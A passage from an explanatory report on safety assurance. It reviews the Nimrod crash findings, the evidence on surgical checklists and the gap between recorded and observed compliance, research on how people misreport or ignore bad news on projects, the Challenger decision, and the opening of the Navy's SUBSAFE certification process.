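BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE was partly right, because most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators could only rank the possible sources of the fuel by likelihood. But the Review had no doubt about the duct's role, and BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards open regardless of what caused the fire. According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber acknowledged at the inquest that a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault contained mistakes.

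The Review strongly criticized ten people: three at BAE, three on the ministry's team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officials who had run military logistics. It also blamed years of cuts and reorganization after a 1998 defense review, including a target to reduce costs by 20 percent in five years.

Critics dispute both when Haddon-Cave said the policy began and whom he blamed for it. *Airworthiness delegation*, a page on a website about military airworthiness, argues that the ministry was already saving money at the expense of safety by 1992, when seven staff who had complained about it received warnings of dismissal. It says Haddon-Cave protected the people responsible by dating the policy to 1998, and blamed innocent officers. If the critics are right about the date, the logistics chiefs inherited much of the problem, which would be a good reason to judge them less harshly but wouldn't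 excuse anyone who signed a safety case without reading it.

Pennington defends the Review's independence in *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review was based on ministry premises and some of its staff came from the ministry, but Pennington thinks its conclusions and Haddon-Cave's willingness to name people prove it was independent. They do suggest that Haddon-Cave wasn't shielding the ministry, but an independent reviewer can still name the wrong people.

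Rae and Alexander instead assume that people acted reasonably given what they believed. This assumption helps explain why a check failed to change anyone's mind, but it can't show whether anyone was negligent. Haddon-Cave also had to answer that question, because the government had asked him to assess responsibility.

### Evidence that safety cases work

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. In 2017 he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly, but warned that they could become a "comfort blanket". He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give crews and mechanics a major role. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety.

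Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, but some of the old problems with safety cases persisted. The authority found that safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting that evidence to the claim of safety. It commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in 2016, and rewrote its guidance.

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer than other methods would, although some AI developers now propose them for their models. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, describe the empirical evidence as weak. The main study of how effective safety cases are, published by NASA in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues consider accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more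 than detailed anecdotes. They also take seriously the engineer Nancy Leveson's objection that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence in favor. Some critics would rather spend the money on strict, detailed standards for each industry.

It would be difficult to test directly whether safety cases prevent accidents, because accidents are rare. Suppose two fleets each fly a million hours, and safety cases halve the accident rate, so one fleet has ten accidents and the other five. Chance alone would split 15 accidents at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time. Real fleets also differ in age, crews and missions, and few companies would pay to certify the same aircraft twice.

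Habli and colleagues therefore suggest also studying the steps between writing a safety case and preventing an accident. Researchers could interview engineers and watch them work, to see whether writing the case helps them understand how the system might fail. They expect the benefit to depend on the system. A more rigorous argument might add little for an ordinary aircraft's wheel brakes, which engineers already understand well, but it might prevent accidents with software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot.

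## What do hospital checklist studies show about recorded and actual checks?

At one Australian hospital, the notes showed 100 percent compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, but observers found 3.5 percent. Researchers can find such gaps by watching operations and comparing what teams do with what they record. They can also count deaths with and without the checklist, because surgeons were performing an estimated 234 million operations a year when it was introduced in 2008. Aircraft accidents, by contrast, are too rare to show easily whether safety cases prevent them.

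### The three pauses

The checklist spreads 19 items over its three pauses.

| Pause | Some of the checks | What they can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, before anesthesia | Identity, site of the operation, consent, allergies, difficult airway, risk of heavy bleeding | The wrong patient or procedure, or an emergency nobody has prepared for |
| Time-out, before the first incision | Introductions, identity and site again, the surgeon's critical steps, antibiotics within the past hour, scans on display | The wrong side of the body, a missed antibiotic, missing equipment |
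| Sign-out, before the patient leaves the room | Counts of needles, sponges and instruments, specimen labels, plans for recovery | A sponge left inside the patient, or a biopsy with the wrong name on it |

At sign-in the patient is normally still awake and can say which knee hurts. The time-out is the last chance to find a mistake before the surgeon cuts.

### Eight hospitals, before and after

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent (about 56 deaths) to 0.8 percent (about 32), and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

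The study had no control group, so some other improvement at the same time might explain the drop in complications. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but that doesn't rule out the effect, since the teams knew about the study either way.

The researchers also recorded whether teams carried out six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent, but results at individual hospitals didn't closely follow this measure. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share stayed at zero after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. Correct use of antibiotics there rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from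 20.5 to 3.6 percent.

Another hospital, in a wealthy country, gave all six measures to 94 percent of its patients both before and after it introduced the checklist. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork might explain the drop, because the checklist also introduced team briefings, but nobody measured their quality. Chance or a change unrelated to the checklist might also explain it.

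### Later trials in Ontario and Norway

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in three months afterward. It covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

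The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. A halving of deaths is therefore very unlikely, but a smaller benefit is possible. If the measured difference was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths in the 106,370 operations after adoption.

Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Departments began using the checklist one after another, in random order, so the researchers could compare departments that had started with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but this drop was not statistically significant.

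The BMJ later debated this evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). David Urbach and Justin Dimick say yes, while Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who helped create the checklist, say no. Urbach and Dimick mention two criticisms of the Norwegian trial. It lacked blinding, so knowledge of who had received the checklist could have influenced the results. The researchers also excluded patients in the checklist group whose teams hadn't complied, which partly undoes the benefit of randomizing.

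### Michigan's intensive-care units

Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported on a program to prevent infections from catheters in large veins in 103 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff used a checklist of five precautions, such as washing their hands and removing catheters that a patient no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit received regular reports of its infection rate. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months.

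England tried to repeat this between 2009 and 2011 with a program called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days, but rates had also been falling in units that had not yet joined. Bion and colleagues (2013), who evaluated the program, thought the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2012) visited English units and found that they collected data and counted infections differently, so even the apparent outcome evidence of an infection rate depends on who takes a blood sample and what they count.

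### What observers found

These outcome studies can show what a checklist does only if researchers know whether teams used it. Several groups have compared fidelity, the degree to which people carry out a check as intended, with whether they recorded the check as done.

For *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021), Brown, Bermingham and colleagues sent observers into operating rooms at Flinders Medical Centre in Australia. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017) compares observations with medical records at several sites. For *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording* (2019), Salgado, Barber and Danic made audio recordings of what teams said at a US hospital.

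Two groups used video. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues studied 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025). Rennie, Soenens and colleagues examined 212 blood vessel operations in Belgium in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (World Journal of Surgery, 2026). The Belgian operations took place in a hybrid operating room, which has built-in imaging machines to guide the surgeon.

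| Setting | In the records | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Flinders, compliance | 100% | 3.5% |
| Several Australian sites, completion | 86% | 27% |
| Copenhagen, share of items completed | 89% | 47% |
| Belgium, share of time-out items completed | 95.5% | 46.8% |
| US hospital, compliance | 97.6% | 73.6% |

The US comparison is weaker evidence than the video studies, because the 97.6 percent is an earlier reported rate and not a record of the same operations. The percentages also measure different things, so the table can't show which hospital was most careful. But in every row the records are more favorable than the observations.

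*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the Belgian study, points out that the person who reports compliance usually belongs to the team and may feel pressure to report that the check went well. The Belgian study also found that experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it thoroughly. A junior nurse who leaves a box blank may therefore be recording a senior surgeon's omission.

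Staff may also sincerely overrate their own performance. According to *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018), operating-room staff in New Zealand rated their own use of the checklist more leniently than outside observers did.

Surgical teams rarely skip the whole checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), operating-room staff discreetly observed 854 operations at ten hospitals. Teams confirmed the correct patient and procedure at least 95 percent of the time, but introduced themselves only 30 percent of the time and discussed expected blood loss only 19 percent. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since people who work together every day know each other's names and a hernia repair seldom involves much bleeding.

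The sign-out is usually the pause that teams complete least reliably. It comes when the operation is nearly over and people are starting to leave. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, cites one study in which teams completed the sign-out in only 2 percent of operations. In the US audio recordings, teams confirmed the counts of sponges, needles and instruments 43 percent of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017).

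Records can also understate what teams do. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) reports on 136 operations observed in Graz, Austria. Observers saw staff tick boxes for questions nobody had answered, but they also saw teams complete a whole pause without documenting it. In one operation, someone mentioned a mismatch in the operative site, and the team carried on with the time-out anyway. A perfectly completed form would not have revealed this, and an auditor who collected such forms would be performing the kind of ritual Michael Power described.

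### How strict scoring widens the gap

A team can complete most of a checklist and still have a very low observed compliance rate. Suppose observers count an operation as compliant only if the team completes all 19 items. A team that completes each item 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, will pass in only 38 percent of operations. At 84 percent per item, it will pass in fewer than 4 percent. If the Flinders observers used such a rule, their 3.5 percent figure could have come from teams that did most of the checks.

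In the eight-hospital study, for example, teams gave antibiotics correctly to 83 percent of the relevant patients after the checklist was introduced, confirmed identity and site aloud for 92 percent, and completed the sponge count for 95 percent. But only 57 percent of patients received all six measures.

Scores based on the share of items completed avoid this problem, but they still depend on what observers count as completed. In Copenhagen, an item counted only if somebody said it aloud during the right pause. The video showed that staff had checked the pulse oximeter, but they mentioned it in only one of 45 operations. They counted sponges and instruments aloud every time, but often more than ten minutes before the final closure, which was too early for the sign-out. They also tended to discuss the patient's position before anesthesia instead of during the time-out.

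Those items and a silent check of the anesthesia machine account for at most about 13 points of the 42-point gap between video and records, assuming the teams discussed positioning in every operation. Strict scoring therefore explains some of the gap but probably not most of it, unless staff also did many other checks silently. For example, teams mentioned antibiotics during sign-in in only 11 percent of operations, and Møller and colleagues did not establish whether patients had received them.

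Whether a silent check should count depends on its purpose. A pulse oximeter works whether or not anyone announces it, but a surgeon's expectation of heavy bleeding does not help the nurse who has to have blood ready unless the surgeon shares it. A sponge count that was correct ten minutes before closure can also be wrong by the end.

### Does fidelity affect results?

One study suggests that doing the checks properly prevents delays. It analyzed 591 operations, according to a summary in the trade publication Periop Leader. Of these, 110 had at least one delay, mostly because equipment was missing or faulty. Adherence to the checklist was about the same in operations with delays (96.3 percent) and without them (95.6 percent). Fidelity, or how properly the checks were done, was lower in operations with delays (77.1 percent) than in those without (80.5 percent).

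This is the pattern to expect if doing the checks faithfully matters and ticking boxes doesn't. But a difference of 3.4 points is small, and the cause could run the other way, because complicated operations need more equipment and give the team more reasons to rush the checklist.

The same difficulty affects studies that link completed checklists to survival. At a Dutch hospital, patients' odds of dying were less than half as high when their teams had fully completed the checklist. But Biffl and colleagues explain that the Dutch researchers also found poor compliance in urgent operations and with sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway.

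Suppose a checklist has no effect. A hospital performs 800 routine operations with a 1 percent death rate and 200 emergencies with a 10 percent death rate. Teams complete the checklist in half of the routine operations and a tenth of the emergencies.

| | Operations | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 420 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Checklist not completed | 580 | 22 | 3.8% |

The completed checklists seem to have cut the death rate by more than half, even though they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for urgency and illness only as far as their records describe them. A fairer comparison includes every patient treated after the hospital introduced the checklist, whether or not the team completed it. Urbach and Dimick report that this comparison showed no statistically significant reduction in deaths in the Dutch study, but Biffl and colleagues say the reduction was significant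 after adjustment for the mix of cases. On either account, the evidence for a benefit is much weaker than the comparison by completion suggests.

The Copenhagen study shows no clear link between checklist completion and outcomes either. Eight of its 45 patients were readmitted within 30 days, too few to support a conclusion. Their teams had completed slightly more of the sign-in than average and slightly less of the sign-out.

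### What narrows the gap

At Flinders, observed compliance rose from 3.5 to 63 percent over four rounds of changes. The hospital replaced its paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff, ran an education campaign, and revised the process in response to staff comments. Observers audited the operating rooms five times, so managers could see whether each change had worked. Some of the improvement may have come from staff knowing that observers would return.

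A randomized study supports video feedback. Overdyk and colleagues (2016) monitored operating rooms remotely and gave some teams feedback in real time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024). Feedback multiplied the odds of complying with the time-out by 3.37, which would raise a compliance rate of 50 percent to about 77 percent. It multiplied the odds of complying with the sign-out by 2.4.

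Hospitals can also use cameras to judge how well staff carry out a checklist, not only how many items they complete. The Belgian researchers scored their videos with a tool called CheckPOINT, which rates adherence, communication, attitude and engagement, each from 1 to 7. Engagement scored lowest. Adherence was lower with the electronic checklist than with paper, but communication was no worse, even though hospitals had worried that staff would attend to the screen instead of each other.

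Sharing leadership of the pauses may improve engagement, but the evidence that it improves compliance is poor. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, observed 100 operations at each of two hospitals in Auckland, New Zealand. Nurses led all three pauses at the first hospital, which had taken part in the original eight-hospital study. At the second, anesthetists, surgeons and nurses shared leadership.

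| | Nurses lead | Shared leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in carried out | 96% | 31% |
| Time-out carried out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign-out carried out | 22% | 9% |
| Involvement of two or more professional groups in sign-in and time-out | Less often | More often |

The hospital with shared leadership involved more people but skipped far more pauses. Its managers had also introduced the checklist on their own, without the training and monitoring of a research study, so leadership may not explain the difference in compliance. A hospital could probably combine the two approaches by giving each pause a different leader and making one person responsible for ensuring that it happens.

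Two hospitals in Singapore redesigned and reintroduced a checklist that their teams were already using in nearly every operation. The rate of use had little room to rise, but teams followed the checklist more closely on every measure. Deaths and serious complications appeared to fall in early figures, but this was again a before-and-after comparison.

### Two readings of the mixed results

Haynes and Gawande think the checklist works when hospitals introduce it well, and they contrast programs in Scotland and South Carolina with Ontario's rapid mandate. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 percent during a national safety program that emphasized the checklist, with no similar fall among patients who didn't have operations. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent at hospitals that completed a checklist program with coaching and team training, but not at other hospitals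 in the state.

Their objection that the Ontario study included many minor day cases is weak, because the death rate among inpatients alone also fell by only about 8 percent, which again could be chance. Their objection that three months after introduction was too early to measure results is also weak, because the eight-hospital study began collecting data in the first week of use. The objection about training is stronger. Critics cited by Møller and colleagues say that staff received written material and no formal training, although 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported a special intervention or educational program.

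Urbach and Dimick think the early studies exaggerated the effect. Most of the checks were already standard in modern hospitals, and none had been proved to reduce surgical deaths on its own. Deaths did not fall across South Carolina as a whole, and hospitals that finish a demanding program may already have been improving. Haynes and Gawande partly accept this last point, but reply that even motivated teams need tools.

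The two sides disagree less about whether hospitals should use the checklist. Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep it because it improves teamwork and gives nurses a larger role.

The checklist probably does not halve deaths everywhere. In the original study, the death rate at the four hospitals in wealthy countries fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance, so the Ontario result contradicts that study less than the headline figures suggest. A smaller benefit is still plausible, particularly where teams had been missing important steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Despite its flaws, the Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist also reduces complications in wealthy countries.

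Ontario's compliance records can't show whether surgical teams used the checklist properly. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations, but those figures come from 2013, at least two years after the operations in the study. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that the Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted them. Teams may have used the checklist properly with little effect, or they may have mostly ticked boxes, in which case the study measured the effect of a mandate to fill in a form. Researchers would have needed observers or recordings in the operating rooms to tell which.

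## Do people hide bad news, or do they believe their own reports?

A nurse who ticks a box for a check that nobody made knows that the record is false. TSB's IT managers load-tested only one of two data centers and seem to have believed that was enough. Both records were misleading, but a promise to protect people who speak up could have helped only the nurse, because the IT managers had no worry to report.

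Researchers explain misleading reports in three main ways. People may hide or soften what they know. They may report a problem accurately to managers who take no notice. Or a whole group may come to regard the problem as acceptable and honestly say so.

### Keeping quiet

The mum effect is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. *Will They Report It?*, by Sajeev and Crnković, credits Rosen and Tesser with the first study of it, which found that people passed on good news much more quickly than bad. Much of the later research is about software projects, where a manager can't judge progress by looking at the product and depends on what people say.

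Researchers usually give students a story and ask what they would do. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, asked 155 undergraduates to imagine learning of a serious bug in software that customers would start using within a week. Some read that the bug would kill patients with radiation, and others read that it would bankrupt clients. It would harm either 99 percent of these people or one in a billion. The students rated how likely they were to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

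| Harm | 99 percent affected | One in a billion affected |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Bankruptcy | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Even when the bug would harm almost nobody, the students leaned toward reporting it.

*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) describes another of Park's experiments, in which 159 students were told about a faulty software module. Either an outside vendor or the student was responsible for the fault, and delivery was either one or twelve months away. Students who could blame the vendor were more willing to report the fault. The nearer deadline also made students more willing, but only indirectly, by strengthening their sense that someone ought to report the fault and that they were responsible for doing so. In Park's statistical model, the total effect of being able to blame the vendor, direct and indirect, was about twice that of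 the nearer deadline (0.26 against 0.12, in standard deviations).

Park also described different workplaces to 250 students. In some, the project manager asked for bad news and welcomed it; in others, he never asked and reacted badly to it. The manager's behavior affected whether students thought speaking up was pointless or dangerous more than anything else in the story. Its effect was about three and a half times that of the company's formal structure, which included whether there were official channels for feedback.

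Fear for one's career is only part of the explanation. Sajeev and Crnković asked 37 graduates to imagine leading a project with a serious fault that nobody else knew about. In the scenario, they were about to leave for a better job abroad, so speaking up couldn't hurt them. On a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 7 (definitely not), their answers averaged 2.0 when asked whether they would tell their supervisor. When asked whether they would go over the supervisor's head if the supervisor did nothing, their answers averaged 3.9, almost exactly "undecided".

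The effect of blame may also depend on culture. *Reporting bad news on software projects* describes an experiment in the United States and South Korea. According to Sajeev and Crnković, a chance to shift the blame made the Americans more willing to report bad news but had no statistically significant effect on the Koreans.

Surveys of people on real projects partly support the experiments about workplaces. Smith, Thompson and Iacovou (2006), in *The Impact of Organizational Ethical Climate on Reporting Behaviors in Information Systems*, surveyed 228 people working on state government projects. The questionnaire opened with a statement that it is "at times necessary" to hold information back, which probably made doing so easier to admit. People admitted to more misreporting if they thought self-interest dominated their organization, and to less if they thought it followed rules strictly. Team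 spirit made no detectable difference. Together, these features of the workplace accounted for only 10 percent of the variation in misreporting.

*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals, found more bias in reports on projects that were large or important, or that had too few controls. Decision-makers most need accurate reports on large and important projects.

### From a student's story to a real program

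These experiments measure what students say they would do, and Park warns that they might not do it. Students may also give the answer that makes them look good, although anonymity reduces that temptation.

The result about deadlines may be especially hard to apply to real programs. HealthCare.gov's staff grew quieter as the launch approached, partly because they were busy. Students in a role-play lose no working time by reporting a fault, and they haven't promised anyone a launch date.

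Participants also learn from the stories that the fault is real and serious. Engineers on a real program often have to work that out first, and they may disagree. A role-play therefore leaves out the stage at which a group might persuade itself that a problem is acceptable, so it can't show whether this happens more or less often than hiding bad news.

The experiments are probably a fair guide to which conditions make people less likely to speak up, particularly where surveys of working professionals show the same effect, but they don't reliably show how many people keep quiet.

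### How often reports are biased

*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that 60 percent of status reports on high-risk IT projects are biased, with 40 percent too favorable and 20 percent too gloomy. But the estimate comes from a simulation based on the views of a few risk experts and 56 project managers, and nobody checked a sample of reports against the true state of the projects. Keil and colleagues say that the exact frequency is unknown. *Misrepresentations and criminal liability in project reporting* (Ojiako, 2023) says that misreporting appears to be the norm, but relies partly on the same research.

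Pessimistic reports can do harm too. A manager may exaggerate a problem to get more time or money, and executives who notice this may then discount a real warning. There is better evidence that optimistic bias does harm, though. Keil and colleagues cite a survey of project managers in which optimistic bias made reports less useful, and other surveys that link poor reporting to poor project results.

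Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine computing projects in one US state. An oversight board reviewed every project and could cut off its funding. The board rated eight of the projects green and one yellow when the researchers chose them. The researchers found misreporting on eight of the nine.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Report a problem where nobody will notice it | Monthly reports included a training plan that staff could not finish on time, but did not list it as a risk |
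| Move unfinished work elsewhere | Managers reported a project as complete and put 31 days of remaining work into later phases too small for the board to oversee |
| Change what is due | Software releases came out on schedule but with fewer functions than promised |
| Choose a convenient number | Reports used a budgeted rate of $60 an hour for contractors, whatever the agency was paying |

Some of these reports contained no false statements. An auditor who read the training plan closely could have worked out that it was impossible, and the staff could later say they had disclosed the problem. Other projects went further. One interviewee described keeping "two sets of books", with real figures for the team and padded ones for the auditors.

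Many staff thought the board was unfair and its reports useless, so they told it as little as they could. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and asked more questions, which made the staff more guarded. The researchers observed this full cycle on five projects. In one meeting, an official asked a project manager whether he had a schedule showing which counties would get the new software next. He said no, although his team had known the order for a month. The team didn't have exact dates, and he had decided to answer only the literal question. The head of his agency soon heard that the project had no schedule at all.

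The one project without misreporting was also the only one whose staff had met with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain. This is only one case, but it suggests that auditors can get more honest reports without being stricter.

### Speaking up without result

The deaf effect is the failure of decision-makers to act on a warning that has reached them. Mark Keil and another researcher interviewed information systems auditors, whose job includes warning about failing projects. Some had stayed silent because they feared for their jobs, while others had spoken up without changing anything. One auditor wrote many reports and took them as high as he could, until managers thanked him over lunch and told him they no longer needed him.

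Another auditor thought that managers had doubted his warning because the head of IT, an operations manager and the project manager all told them otherwise. The managers saw one outsider disagreeing with three people who knew the project well, so believing the three may have been a mistake, but it wasn't obviously unreasonable.

Experiments also suggest that people's response to bad news depends on who reports it. In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014), people ignored bad news from someone who had no official duty to report it or didn't seem credible. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* describes an experiment in which decision-makers were willing to scale a project back if they saw the message as relevant. *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) argues that managers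 are more likely to heed a warning from someone they see as a partner than from someone they see as an opponent.

The wording of a warning can also help. In the experiment reported in *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms*, managers were less likely to ignore an auditor who mentioned how others usually behave in such cases. In a companion experiment, visible backing from top management made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help auditors whom managers saw as opponents, but it may have harmed those they saw as partners.

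Managers may also ignore warnings because the warnings carry little information. If 30 percent of projects are going to fail, and an auditor warns about 90 percent of those and 80 percent of the sound ones, a project that gets a warning has about a 33 percent chance of failing, barely more than the 30 percent for all projects. If the auditor warns about only 10 percent of the sound ones, that chance is 79 percent. Requiring managers to answer every warning would be very useful in the second case but mostly a waste of time in the first.

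### Getting used to the problem

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the main source for the normalization of deviance, the idea that groups sincerely come to accept a danger. Many people believed that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, but gave it up after studying documents from before the accident and interviewing people who had taken part. She found that NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had repeatedly gone through the same steps with the O-rings:

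1. Engineers found damage that they had not expected.
2. An official decision acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. Engineers studied the damage and how much margin was left.
4. They judged the risk acceptable, and managers formally approved that judgment.
5. The shuttle flew and returned safely.

Damage that had once surprised the engineers was now familiar, so only worse damage would alarm them next time. Each increase in accepted damage may look small to the people who approve it, but if reviewers accept 20 percent more at every review, by the eighth they will be accepting more than four times the original amount.

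Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly traded safety for schedule. She pointed out that they had mostly followed NASA's rules, which allowed waivers. Engineers at Thiokol, including some who later opposed Challenger's launch, had recommended accepting the erosion on earlier flights. Managers had also postponed launches before, including Challenger's own. And losing a shuttle would hurt NASA far more than another delay, so a manager who expected a disaster had good reason to wait. Vaughan acknowledged that the schedule created pressure, but she thought this pressure had shaped what people saw as normal, so they did not feel they were choosing between safety and time.

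The sociologist Charles Perrow replied, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. His best evidence comes from the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch in the cold, and NASA's booster managers challenged them. During a break in the discussion, one of Thiokol's executives told its vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' support. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation.

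The engineers in that discussion had clearly not accepted the risk. Six months earlier one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a company memo that the joint could cause deaths. So Vaughan's account fits the years of earlier flights better than the last evening, when some people overruled others.

Vaughan's argument about the consequences of a disaster shows only that managers did not expect to lose the shuttle. People can still take a risk they think is small, and they may think it small partly because they want to launch. If pressure affects people without their noticing, as Vaughan believed, we can't judge from their sincerity afterward how much it influenced them.

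### Who has to prove what

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the presidential commission that the company had ended up trying, and failing, to prove that the boosters would not work. In an ordinary readiness review, it had to prove that they would work. Investigators found the same reversal of the burden of proof in the Columbia and Starliner cases.

Vaughan saw less of a reversal. She argued that NASA's managers always attacked weak data, and that they held a recommendation against launching to the same standard as one in favor. Using the same standard for both favors the existing plan when neither side has good enough data to meet it, and the plan that evening was to launch.

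The engineers' data were weak. They pointed out that hot gas had leaked badly past the O-rings on the coldest flight, at 53°F, but gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The commission later looked at every flight with usable data, including those without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage. Because NASA effectively required proof of danger rather than proof of safety, the temperatures that Thiokol's engineers were missing that evening counted against them instead of being a reason to wait.

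A manager can't demand complete proof of safety either, because then no rocket would ever fly and anyone with a vague doubt could stop a launch. Agreeing on limits in advance is more practical. For example, a program could allow a booster to fly only at temperatures where it had already flown or passed tests. Under that rule, the engineers would have needed only the forecast to show that the morning would be colder than 53°F.

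### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What investigators should find | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| People hid the problem | Private views that are gloomier than the official report | Protect people who speak up |
| Managers ignored a warning | A clear warning that reached them and got no reasoned answer | Require a written answer |
| The group accepted the problem | Private and official views that agree, and a standard that has loosened over time | Set the criteria before the results come in |

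A program can look for some of these signs before anything goes wrong. If the official report gives a 95 percent chance of passing the final test, a manager could ask the engineers for anonymous estimates. An average of 60 percent would suggest that people are hiding their doubts. If the anonymous average is also 95 percent, but only 60 percent of the team's earlier predictions at that level came true, the engineers are probably reporting what they believe, so protecting them from punishment won't correct the estimate.

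A person can also hide bad news while believing their own forecast. *A tale behind Mum Effect* (Ramingwong and Ramingwong, 2013) describes a newly promoted manager who knew of a serious problem with a company's administrative software. He didn't tell his superiors because he was confident that he could fix it. The problem grew, and the company scrapped the project after two years.

The Challenger case has evidence for all three explanations. Boisjoly's memo stayed inside his company, managers overruled a warning they had heard, and years of accepting O-ring erosion had made that warning harder to defend. Investigators who stop at the first explanation that fits may recommend only part of what a program needs.

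Remedies can also interfere with each other. A board that sets fixed criteria and demands written answers adds scrutiny, and on the state projects scrutiny made people less candid when they thought the auditors were looking for someone to embarrass. Staff there could also meet a fixed requirement, such as a release date, by delivering a release with less in it.

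## Which practices have made readiness reports more accurate?

On April 10, 1963, the US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints, on the condition that the testing didn't delay the ship. They found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints, any of which might have to withstand sea pressure.

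Nobody knows exactly what happened, but the Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks. Within two months the Navy had created a submarine safety program called SUBSAFE. After the loss of Columbia, Congress asked how SUBSAFE worked. Sullivan, the officer responsible for its technical requirements, described it in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

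### How the Navy certifies a submarine

SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the parts that bring it back to the surface if it floods. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark the SUBSAFE parts on diagrams of each design, so everyone knows which parts are critical before anyone reports on them.

Each certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning records made during the work, such as weld forms, pressure test results and the signature of the worker responsible. Without this evidence the Navy won't certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". This rule can reject good work, but it also means the Navy can't accept the kind of reassurance that TSB accepted from its supplier.

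Three separate offices take part in the decision:

1. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, uses a formal checklist to collect the evidence.
2. The technical authority, which owns the requirements, and the safety office both review the evidence.
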